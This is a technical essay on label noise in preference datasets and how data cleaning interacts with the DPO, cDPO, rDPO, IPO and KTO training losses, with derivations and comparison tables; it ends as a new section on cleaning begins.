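# How the cleaning of preference data interacts with noise-robust training losses

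## Preference data, the errors in it, and the question

Developers train language models on pairs of responses labeled "better" and "worse". Many of those labels are wrong, so developers often clean the pairs first. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) applied one cleaning step to a safety dataset. The average score of a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) rose from 6.318 to 8.478, while that of a model trained by Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) fell from 3.826 to 3.369.

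Both runs started from Llama3-8B and used the same pairs, and the same reward model, a model trained to score responses, graded the results. Only the loss, the function that training minimises, differed. Unless chance produced the gap, the value of the cleaning depended on the loss used in training.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels come from different kinds of judges. Crowdworkers chose between two replies for Anthropic-HH (also known as HH-RLHF), GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and visitors to the Chatbot Arena website vote between two anonymous models.

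To learn from such labels one needs a model of how they arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden quality, or reward, r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Under this model, some labels will favour the worse response even when nobody has made a mistake. If two responses differ in quality by 0.4, about 40% of labels will do so.

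DPO fits this model directly to the language model's own probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. Start from the goal of earning high reward while staying close to a reference model, the frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A number β sets the price of moving away from it. The best model π* for that goal takes each response's probability under the reference model π_ref and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

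π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains, with the model in training π in place of π*, is the margin:

z = β [log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x))]

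The margin measures how far training has moved the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold since training began. Over responses of several hundred tokens, a small shift at each token is enough to produce that change.

Put z where Bradley-Terry has the difference in reward, and the probability of the observed label is σ(z). The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

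L = −log σ(z)

The slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)). Each training step therefore raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model still gives to the opposite label. At the start, z is 0 for every pair and the weight is 0.5. At z = 3 the weight is about 0.05, and it never reaches zero. At z = −3 it is 0.95. This is sensible if the labels are right, because the pairs the model gets most wrong need the most correction. But if the model has learned from thousands of other pairs to prefer the better response, a pair whose label is backwards gets nearly the maximum weight, in the wrong direction. Conservative DPO, robust DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and KTO each replace this weighting rule with a different one.

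### Four defects

"Noisy" is the usual word for bad preference data, and it covers at least four different things.

The simplest kind of error in preference data is a slip by the annotator. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, found a conversation in Anthropic-HH in which a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other suggestions. In the rejected response, the assistant suggests dancing, a walk on the beach and cooking together. In the chosen response, it claims to be an expert on board games and offers to design a new one. The annotator probably misread or misclicked. Errors like this are random flips if they are equally likely for every pair. A dataset's true flip rate, written ε*, is the share of its labels that are actually reversed.

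Other errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on what is in the pair. The standard example is a bias toward long answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged pairs a second time, with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The results were compatible with annotators responding more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. Favoring the longer answer is not always a mistake, since it can contain more useful analysis. AI judges also tend to favor longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, they picked the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and humans did so in 60.2%, though length and content again varied together.

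Labels that consistently favour one kind of response are not always wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether human labels favour responses that agree with the user. In Anthropic-HH, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of that gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On Chatbot Arena, however, the gap in favour of agreement reached 23.4 percentage points for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, which is hard to defend.

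*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing models, mentions that voters may favour longer or more confident answers and that some vote without reading both responses carefully. A single reversed label could come from either process, so distinguishing them requires looking at the pattern across many pairs.

Other pairs are near-ties, where neither label would be a mistake. In one example from Yeh and colleagues' dataset, a user asks for more places to visit in San Diego; one response proposes Legoland and the zoo, the other shopping and craft beer. Training still needs a label, and Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard DPO treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Labels for near-ties are also unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people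 repeated their judgments after three days, and their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

Finally, the prompt may be impossible to answer properly, or both responses may be bad. In one Anthropic-HH conversation, a user plans to rob a neighbour's house, and both responses help with the planning. Yeh and Li found prompts that ask for a list of product descriptions without giving any data about the products, so the model can only invent the details. Some annotation schemes allow for such cases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, let annotators mark that neither response was valid. Without that option, annotators must pick a winner anyway, and DPO then makes one bad response more likely relative to the other.

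The idea of a reversed label fits only the first two defects, the random flip and the systematic error. It fits systematic error only in part, because a bias toward length still produces the right label whenever the longer answer is better. A near-tie has no firm preference to reverse. When both responses help a burglar, one may be marginally less harmful, but swapping the labels still leaves a pair that teaches nothing worth learning. This matters because several robust losses take an assumed flip rate ε as a setting, and a flip rate cannot represent the last two defects.

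### How much of the data is unreliable

The most direct estimate comes from relabelling by hand. Yeh and colleagues drew 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, half from its "helpful" part and half from its "harmless" part, and had three members of their own lab judge whether the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad. The majority vote reversed the original label on 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad on another 25%. All three judges gave different answers on fewer than 5%. Because the sample is small, both 25% figures have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately. Even so, about half of the problem pairs were ones where both responses were bad, which a flip rate doesn't measure. Among the pairs with low agreement, mislabelling explained 2% of cases, and differences in taste,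 criteria or thresholds explained 94%.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants judge pairs from the same dataset. They matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, against 63% agreement between the dataset's own researchers and annotators. Either side of a disagreement can be mistaken, so the 44% disagreement is not an error rate. If both sides erred independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about a quarter of the time, and 56.1% about a third. These estimates are close to the hand-relabelled figure, but they count every near-tie as an error. Wu's main experiment suggests that people hold these preferences weakly. On some trials, Wu showed participants the response they had not picked, presented it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

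Software gives cheaper estimates with a much wider spread. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels a classifier finds improbable:

| Dataset | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| SHP | 47.8% |
| Anthropic-HH | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% |

These labels apply to single responses, not pairs, so none of the percentages is a flip rate. A response can be correctly labeled "chosen" because it is better than the alternative and still look poor on its own. PKU-SafeRLHF, at the bottom, is the dataset from the opening example. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, its labels recorded how severe the harm in a response was. Severity may be much easier to predict than which of two responses a person would prefer.

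Other studies measure how often annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs where everyone had voted for a tie or expressed only a slight preference. More than three quarters of these disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Hallucinations and other response errors played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

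Chatbot Arena voters don't have to pick a winner. They can also call a tie or vote that "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change, and found that 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Ties are more common between closely matched models, for which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1%.

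An older, often repeated estimate puts the noise in preference data at 20–40%. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) compiled this range from earlier reports on human annotators, AI judges and reward models, defining noise as disagreement with a ground truth such as an expert's preference. The range is sound as a rough warning but a poor guide to setting ε, because it mixes reversed labels with close calls. For Anthropic-HH, the best available guess, based on 160 pairs, is that about a quarter of the labels are reversed. Nobody has published a comparable figure for most other datasets.

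### What developers do to the pairs

Curation means any choice about which pairs to keep, relabel or create before training. Cleaning is the part of curation that looks for unreliable pairs and removes them or flips their labels.

Deleting pairs and swapping their labels can rely on the same detector. In the benchmark behind the opening example, one method scores each pair with six reward models and marks it as unreliable if more than half of them score the rejected response higher. One version deletes the marked pairs, and another swaps their labels. Deleting usually worked better. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 marked pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, which swapping labels cannot fix, and some had been labelled correctly. However, deleting shrinks the dataset and discards good pairs along with bad ones.

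Developers can also curate data without looking for wrong labels. They can choose prompts, for instance by keeping the 6,000 that an automatic tagger rates as most complex. They can select by difficulty, using a measure such as how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. They can also select by the gap between the scores that a reward model or a panel of judges gave the two responses. A large gap makes the label more trustworthy, but a dataset with only large gaps leaves out fine distinctions, so *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) mixes near-misses with easy pairs.

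The last option is to build pairs whose responses differ clearly. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from the model itself and grouped them at random into four pairs, which does not ensure that the two responses differ much. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a stricter method for a test set of school mathematics problems. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct one had to score at least 2 points higher under a reward model. The score requirement was needed because the reward model often rated wrong answers above right ones.

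### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a developer trains four models, using two losses on raw and on cleaned data, and grades them all on the same test. The scores here are invented:

| | Raw data | Cleaned data | Gain from cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Robust loss | 66 | 72 | +6 |

An interaction is the difference in how much the same curation step helps two losses. Here, cleaning adds 6 points with the robust loss and 10 with the standard loss, so the interaction is 6 − 10 = −4. Reading down the columns gives the same number, because the robust loss adds 6 points on raw data and 2 on cleaned data, and 2 − 6 = −4.

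Two remedies are substitutes if using one reduces the gain from the other, as in this table, and complements if it increases that gain. With the other three scores fixed, the dividing line is a bottom-right score of 76, where the two gains add up. A score of 80 would make cleaning and the robust loss complements. A score of 64 would mean that cleaning made the robust loss perform worse, as in the opening example.

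Cleaning and a robust loss can be worth combining even when they are substitutes. The model that received both had the best score in the table, 72, although the robust loss added less than it would have without cleaning. Whether the 2 extra points are worthwhile depends on the resources the robust loss requires.

Interactions are also harder to measure than gains. An interaction combines four scores, so if their run-to-run variations are independent and equal in size, its standard error is twice that of a single score. A test with a ceiling can also make cleaning and a robust loss look like substitutes, because a model that already scores 95 out of 100 has little room to improve.

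How a developer should combine cleaning and robust losses depends on how the two interact. If they are substitutes, using whichever takes fewer resources may be enough. If they are complements, doing too little of one reduces the benefit of the other. If a cleaning step can improve training with one loss and harm it with another, the developer can't safely choose the data first and the loss afterwards.

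## What each loss does with a mislabelled pair

How much cleaning helps depends on how the loss treats mislabelled pairs left in the data. Two quantities describe this: the weight of each pair in a training step, and the target, which is the margin at which the gradients from conflicting labels cancel.

For DPO, take two responses A and B, let z be the margin in favour of A, and suppose that a share q of the labels favour A. The average loss is

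−q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z)

and its slope is σ(z) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = q. When 70% of the labels favour A, the target is a margin of 0.85.

Most datasets hold one label per pair, so the meaning of "share of labels" depends on how the model groups pairs. If the model treats many pairs alike because their responses differ in the same way, q is the share within that group, and a few wrong labels only lower the target margin. If the model memorises each pair separately, the pair's single label is the whole share. The target margin is then infinite, and a reversed label pulls the margin toward infinity in the wrong direction. Real training lies between these two cases, and a loss that does well in one can do badly in the other.

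Random flips have a simple effect on q. If a share q* of the labels would favour A without errors, and flips strike at rate ε*, the share in the data is

q = (1 − ε*)q* + ε*(1 − q*), or equivalently 2q − 1 = (1 − 2ε*)(2q* − 1)

Random flips move the share of labels favouring each response toward one half. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a 90% share becomes 70%, and DPO's target margin falls from 2.20 to 0.85. The target keeps the correct sign as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so with enough data DPO still ranks the two responses correctly, but with too small a margin between them.

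### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε and averages the DPO loss over the two possibilities:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

Classification researchers know this as label smoothing. Since −log σ(−z) equals z − log σ(z), the formula simplifies to

L = −log σ(z) + εz

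The added term lowers DPO's weight by ε at every margin, to 1 − σ(z) − ε. With ε at 0.25, the weight starts at 0.25 when the margin is zero, reaches zero at a margin of 1.10 and is negative beyond that, so training reduces any margin above 1.10. Memorising a single label can therefore move its pair's margin no further than log((1 − ε)/ε), whether the label is right or wrong.

When a share q of the labels favour A, smoothing replaces q with a share closer to one half, and the target becomes

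σ(z) = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

This is the same expression as the one for random flips, so DPO trained on labels flipped at rate ε has, on average, exactly the loss that cDPO has on the clean labels. Running cDPO on the flipped labels therefore smooths them twice. A true share of 90% becomes 70% after the flips and 60% after the loss is applied, and the target drops to 0.41. cDPO thus adds to the effect of random flips instead of correcting it. The argument for cDPO rests on the memorising case, where cDPO, unlike DPO, has a stopping point.

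*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares cDPO with the natural loss for noisy labels, which is the negative logarithm of the observed label's probability. If labels are flipped at rate ε, that probability is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). cDPO averages the logarithms of σ(z) and σ(−z) with the same weights, instead of taking the logarithm of their average. By Jensen's inequality, this makes cDPO an upper bound on the natural loss.

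The substitution matters more than "upper bound" suggests. The weight under the mixture loss is

(1 − 2ε)σ(z)σ(−z) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)]

which goes to zero at both ends. With ε at 0.25 and a margin of −3, it is 0.08, compared with 0.70 for cDPO. The mixture loss would almost ignore a label that the model strongly contradicts. Its target is also the right one, because setting the mixture equal to q and solving for σ(z) recovers the share before the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues set both losses aside because neither one, averaged over the flips, equals the clean DPO loss. For the mixture loss that seems a weak objection, since its lowest point is where it should be.

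### Robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO), their own proposal, passes the test they set. Write ℓ(z) for the DPO loss −log σ(z). The rDPO loss subtracts the loss for the opposite label and rescales:

L = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it is unbiased, take a pair whose margin toward the truly better response is z. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the loss is as written. With probability ε the label is reversed, and z and −z trade places. In the average of the two cases the terms in ℓ(−z) cancel, leaving

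[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(z) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z)

because (1 − ε)² − ε² is just 1 − 2ε. On average, then, the noisy labels give the loss that clean labels would have given.

The same simplification as before turns the formula into

L = −log σ(z) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] z

rDPO adds a constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), to DPO's weight, whereas cDPO reduces the weight. The constant is 0.5 when ε is 0.25 and 2 when ε is 0.4. A reversed label therefore does more damage under rDPO than under DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The method works because correct labels also push harder, and they outnumber the reversed ones. Averaged over the label flips, the net push toward the better response is 1 − σ(z), the same as for DPO on clean labels. Plain DPO on the noisy labels has a net push of only 1 − σ(z) − ε.

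Nothing in this procedure identifies a bad pair or discounts it. The correction is statistical, and it works only where many pairs bear on the same margin. In that case the pushes balance where

q[1 − σ(z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)] = (1 − q)[σ(z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)]

which gives the target σ(z) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With q at 0.7 and ε at 0.25 this is 0.9, the share before the flips.

The formula breaks down if q is above 1 − ε or below ε, because σ(z) would have to lie outside the range from 0 to 1. A memorised label is the extreme case. Under rDPO, its weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so the loss keeps decreasing without limit as the margin grows. When the model memorises labels, rDPO is therefore more exposed to a wrong label than DPO, and cDPO is less exposed.

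The correction also makes the loss noisier. Random flips give the rDPO loss of a pair a variance of ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)². Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without changing the best model. But this shrinks the useful signal and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't improve.

This cost reappears in their main theorem. It bounds the gap in expected reward between the trained model and the best possible one. For n pairs and a model with d parameters, the gap is of order

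1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

rDPO on noisy labels needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels to reach a given gap. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate ε of 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. The bound doesn't show how far plain DPO would fall behind rDPO when both train on noisy labels.

The theorem assumes that flips are random and that the developer knows their rate. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation. Cleaning changes the true rate, a problem the next section discusses. The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model apart from the flips, and that the parameters stay within a fixed bound. This bound prevents margins from growing without limit, as they do in the memorising case.

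The policy must also be log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of fixed features. This is roughly like training only the last layer of the network. The general version of the theorem, which covers full neural networks, contains terms that do not vanish however much data there is.

The remaining assumption, coverage, is that the reference model's responses vary along every feature that matters. Otherwise, the labels carry no information about some of those features. Raheja and Pochhi describe a related result for training on a fixed dataset. Methods such as DPO and IPO need data that cover the responses of every candidate model, while reinforcement learning, which generates new responses as it goes, needs to cover only those of the best one. Public datasets often contain responses from other models, so developers can't assume this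 condition holds. The bound is best read as describing how the harm from noise grows with ε, not as a guarantee for any particular training run.

### Identity preference optimization

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) originally proposed IPO to handle labels that agree too well, rather than wrong labels. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model fits only when the difference in reward is infinite. The best model under that difference gives B probability zero whatever the value of β, so β no longer keeps the model near its reference as it is supposed to.

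Unanimous labels are common when few people annotate each pair. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and a single annotator's choice is always unanimous. The older approach, which trains a separate reward model and then applies reinforcement learning, is less affected by this. Azar and colleagues attribute the difference to underfitting, because the reward model never reaches the infinite values that fit the labels best. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

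The remedy, IPO, starts from a more general objective, which maximises the average of an increasing function Ψ of the probability that one response beats another, minus β times the divergence from the reference model. When Bradley-Terry holds, DPO is equivalent to setting Ψ to the log-odds, so raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO sets Ψ to the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1.

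Solving for the best model gives a condition on each pair of responses. The difference in their log-ratios, z/β, must equal the difference in their average win rates divided by β. To turn this into a loss, Azar and colleagues use each label twice, once as a win for the chosen response and once as a loss for the rejected one:

½[(z/β − 1/β)² + (z/β)²] = (z/β − 1/(2β))² + a constant

Multiplying by β² leaves the usual form:

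L = (z − 1/2)²

Some texts, Raheja and Pochhi among them, write the target as 1 instead of 1/2, which amounts to halving β.

The weight is 1 − 2z. It is 1 at the start, zero at a margin of 1/2, and negative after that. When labels conflict, the pushes balance where q(1 − 2z) = (1 − q)(1 + 2z), so the target is

z = (2q − 1)/2

In a toy case, the reference model finds two responses, A and B, equally likely, and A is always preferred. IPO then gives A a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1, while DPO gives it 100% at both. Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three possible responses, with one label for each pair and a consistent ranking. DPO converged on the top response at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. These tests establish the mechanism, but they involve no language model and no wrong labels.

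Random flips multiply 2q − 1 by 1 − 2ε*, so they scale every IPO target by the same factor. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, every target halves, just as it would if β were doubled on clean labels. A developer can undo this effect by tuning β on reliable test data, without estimating the flip rate.

Flipped labels shrink DPO's targets unevenly. At the same flip rate, a pair with a true preference share of 60% loses half its target, while a pair with a share of 99% loses about three quarters, so no single change to β restores them all.

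Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction also works for IPO. It adds little there, because the corrected loss is ordinary IPO with a target of 1/(2(1 − 2ε)) instead of 1/2.

IPO also closely resembles cDPO. With ε set to 0.378, cDPO has the same target as IPO for a unanimous label, 0.5. When three quarters of the labels favour A, cDPO's target is 0.246 and IPO's is 0.25. They differ mainly in how they treat a label that the model strongly contradicts. cDPO's weight can't exceed 1 − ε, but IPO's grows in proportion to the distance from the target and reaches 7 at a margin of −3. IPO protects against wrong labels by keeping all margins small, so that few pairs get that far from the target.

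### Kahneman-Tversky optimization

KTO does away with the pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. To use preference data, they mark each chosen response as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. A response y to a prompt x gets the score

u = β[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − k]

where k, the reference point, measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its reference. They estimate k by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch and averaging the log-ratios, with zero as the minimum. The loss is then

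λ_D(1 − σ(u)) for a desirable response, and λ_U σ(u) for an undesirable one

The two constants let a developer give one kind of response more importance, and both are 1 by default.

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive the further away they are. KTO's value function, the S-shaped curve σ(u), also levels off at both ends. Its slope, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), sets the weight of an example and is 0.25 at the reference point (u = 0), 0.045 at u = ±3, and 0.007 at u = ±5. By contrast, DPO's loss flattens only where the model already agrees with the label.

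If the model has learned to rate a response as very poor but the response is labelled desirable, KTO gives the example almost no weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this may help, because real feedback is noisy and the example may be mislabelled. But the label may also be correct and the example merely hard, in which case the model misses something it needed to learn. They warn that this can cause underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. A lower β keeps scores near the middle of the curve, where hard examples still affect training and, by the same logic, mislabelled ones do too.

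One of their experiments tested the shape of the curve by training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, first with the usual S-curve and then with log σ(u), which, as in DPO, keeps its slope when the model contradicts the label. With log σ(u), the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 53.5 to 42.5, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 43.2. Levelling off at both ends clearly helped, but the experiment did not vary the labels, so it is uncertain whether the benefit came from discounting wrong ones.

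KTO's targets are also unlike the others. If a share q of the labels mark response A as desirable and the constants are equal, the average loss for A is

q(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − q)σ(u) = q + (1 − 2q)σ(u)

For any q above one half, this keeps falling as u rises, so training pushes u towards the majority label without settling at a finite value, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Random flips multiply 1 − 2q by 1 − 2ε* without changing its sign, so they weaken the average push but do not change where it leads. KTO therefore tolerates random flips in large samples without any estimate of ε, provided the reference point is held fixed, as it is within each training step.

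The result does not hold when the constants are unequal. At the upper end of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for balanced data, λ_D is 1.5 and λ_U is 1. A response then gains probability whenever more than 40% of its labels are favourable, so if annotators split 55 to 45 over a pair, both responses gain probability.

The KTO paper's theorem on contradictory labels compares DPO with KTO when a majority p prefers A but the reference model strongly favours B. The optimal DPO model multiplies the reference odds of A over B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). For a 60% majority and β = 0.1, this factor is about 58, so if the reference model favours B by more than 58 to 1, B remains the likelier response even after perfect training. A KTO update, by contrast, always raises the odds of A.

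The theorem compares DPO's end point with the direction of KTO's next step, which makes KTO look somewhat better than it is. DPO also raises the odds of A, but it stops when it reaches its target, whereas KTO has no such stopping point. The theorem concerns two responses with conflicting labels, although Ethayarajh and colleagues present it as a result about intransitive feedback. In a true cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, and neither loss pushes the model away from its starting point.

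Their practical advice, based on these results, is that DPO should do better when preferences contain little noise and intransitivity, and KTO when the preferences contain enough of both. If so, cleaning should shift the advantage toward DPO, which matches the direction of the scores Yeh and Li reported. The argument doesn't explain why KTO's own score would fall.

Pairs with two bad responses pose a separate problem for KTO. It treats the chosen response as good in its own right and raises its probability, whereas DPO can fit the pair by lowering the rejected response's probability and leaving the chosen one's unchanged.

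### The weights and targets compared

The first table shows the weight of one pair at different margins, with ε at 0.25 for cDPO and rDPO. A negative margin means the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label. The KTO figures are calculated for two responses that lie equally far on either side of the reference point.

| Loss | z = −3 | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
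| DPO | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| IPO | 7.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −5.00 |
| KTO | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Changing the learning rate rescales a whole row, so only comparisons within a row mean much. A strongly contradicted label has 1.9 times the weight of a fresh pair at z = 0 under DPO, 2.8 times under cDPO, 1.5 times under rDPO and 7 times under IPO. Only KTO gives it less weight than a fresh pair, at 0.6 times. KTO can do this only after the model has learned the right pattern from other pairs, because at the start every score is zero and every example has the full weight.

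The second table shows targets when a quarter of the labels have flipped at random and ε has the correct value.

| Loss | True share 60% | True share 90% | One memorised label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.41 | 2.20 | no limit |
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.85 | no limit |
| cDPO | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| rDPO | 0.41 | 2.20 | no limit |
| IPO | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| KTO | no limit | no limit | no limit |

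rDPO matches the clean DPO targets in the first two columns, and only cDPO and IPO have a finite target in the last. "Noise-robust" can therefore mean recovering the margin that clean labels would have produced, or limiting what any one label can do. None of these losses does both.

Systematic errors can do the most harm under rDPO and KTO, the two losses that cope best with random flips in large samples. If annotators lean toward long answers, so that only 40% of labels favour the shorter answer when it is better, the target for the better answer is negative under every loss. It is −0.41 for DPO, −0.20 for cDPO and −0.10 for IPO. For rDPO with ε at 0.25 it is −0.85, because the correction assumes that random flips have hidden a stronger preference and so strengthens a preference that is wrong. Under KTO, the model's preference for the longer answer grows without limit. Once the model has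 learned to favour length, it contradicts the correct labels on short answers, and KTO gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts.

### When training stops early

All these targets describe where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers usually stop after one or a few passes through the data, partly to avoid memorising it. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses this shorter training for a family of losses that depend only on the margin, including DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is max(0, 1 − z).

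The setting is simple enough to solve. A point on a high-dimensional sphere stands for the network's internal representation of each prompt. There are two possible one-token answers, and the points form two clusters according to which answer is right. A parameter γ measures how tightly the clusters are packed. Labels flip at random with probability ε, and training continues only while the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. The outcome of interest is the risk, which is the share of new examples for which the margin has the wrong sign.

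With N training examples in d dimensions, and clusters that lie far enough apart, the theorem states that with high probability the risk is at most a constant times

exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

provided that the flip rate is below one half by a gap of order ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N / N). Below that threshold, the flip rate does not appear in the bound at all.

This is because all margins are zero at the start of training, so every pair has the same weight and the first step moves the model along the average of the labelled examples. In expectation, random flips shrink that average by a factor of 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, and only the direction decides which answer wins. Chance variation turns the average slightly, by an amount that shrinks as N grows. The model can start to rank answers wrongly when the shortened average is no longer large compared with that variation. The number of examples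 needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. The number rDPO needs depends on the flip rate in the same way, although the proofs have little in common.

The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on γ. With 512 dimensions, the exponent in the bound is about −34 when γ is 1, which makes errors negligible. When γ is 1/8, the exponent is about −0.75, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. At a flip rate of one half, the labels carry no information and the risk is one half. Near that point, the risk rises roughly linearly with the flip rate.

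Im and Li checked the pattern on Llama models with sets of statements that express a particular trait. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of statements for and against a "willingness to make acausal trades" were 18.3 units apart, while those for a "desire to remove safety precautions" were only 5.1 apart. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the first set than on the second, whether the loss was DPO, IPO or SLiC. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets more widely and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated less. The amount of noise that is tolerable in a dataset therefore depends partly on the model being trained. The statements are much simpler than pairs of long responses, whose quality differs in many ways at once.

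The paper leaves noise-robust losses to future work, but its theorem places only mild conditions on the loss. The loss must slope downward at a margin of zero, and its curvature must have an upper limit. cDPO and rDPO seem to meet both conditions, since each only adds a linear term to the DPO loss. If the theorem does extend to them, the choice among these losses should matter little early in training, when their gradients point in nearly the same direction. It should matter more as margins grow and the weights diverge.

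The theory also covers near-ties in which labels become less reliable the closer the two answers are. It is less informative about systematic errors. Im and Li expect the result to hold when flip rates vary from example to example, with the average rate in place of ε, because their proof limits the number of flipped labels. But if the flips fall mostly on short answers, they can change the direction of the average vector as well as shorten it, and stopping early does not prevent the change in direction.

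They suggest measuring, before training, how far apart the model's representations of preferred and non-preferred responses are. If the two are well separated, a standard loss may be enough despite the noise; otherwise, they recommend a loss designed for noisy labels.

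## How cleaning changes what the losses assume

Cleaning changes the flip rate, the number of pairs and the kind of error that remains, all of which the losses depend on. A worked example illustrates the size of these changes. It uses an invented dataset and filter, and is derived from the published loss formulas rather than run as an experiment.

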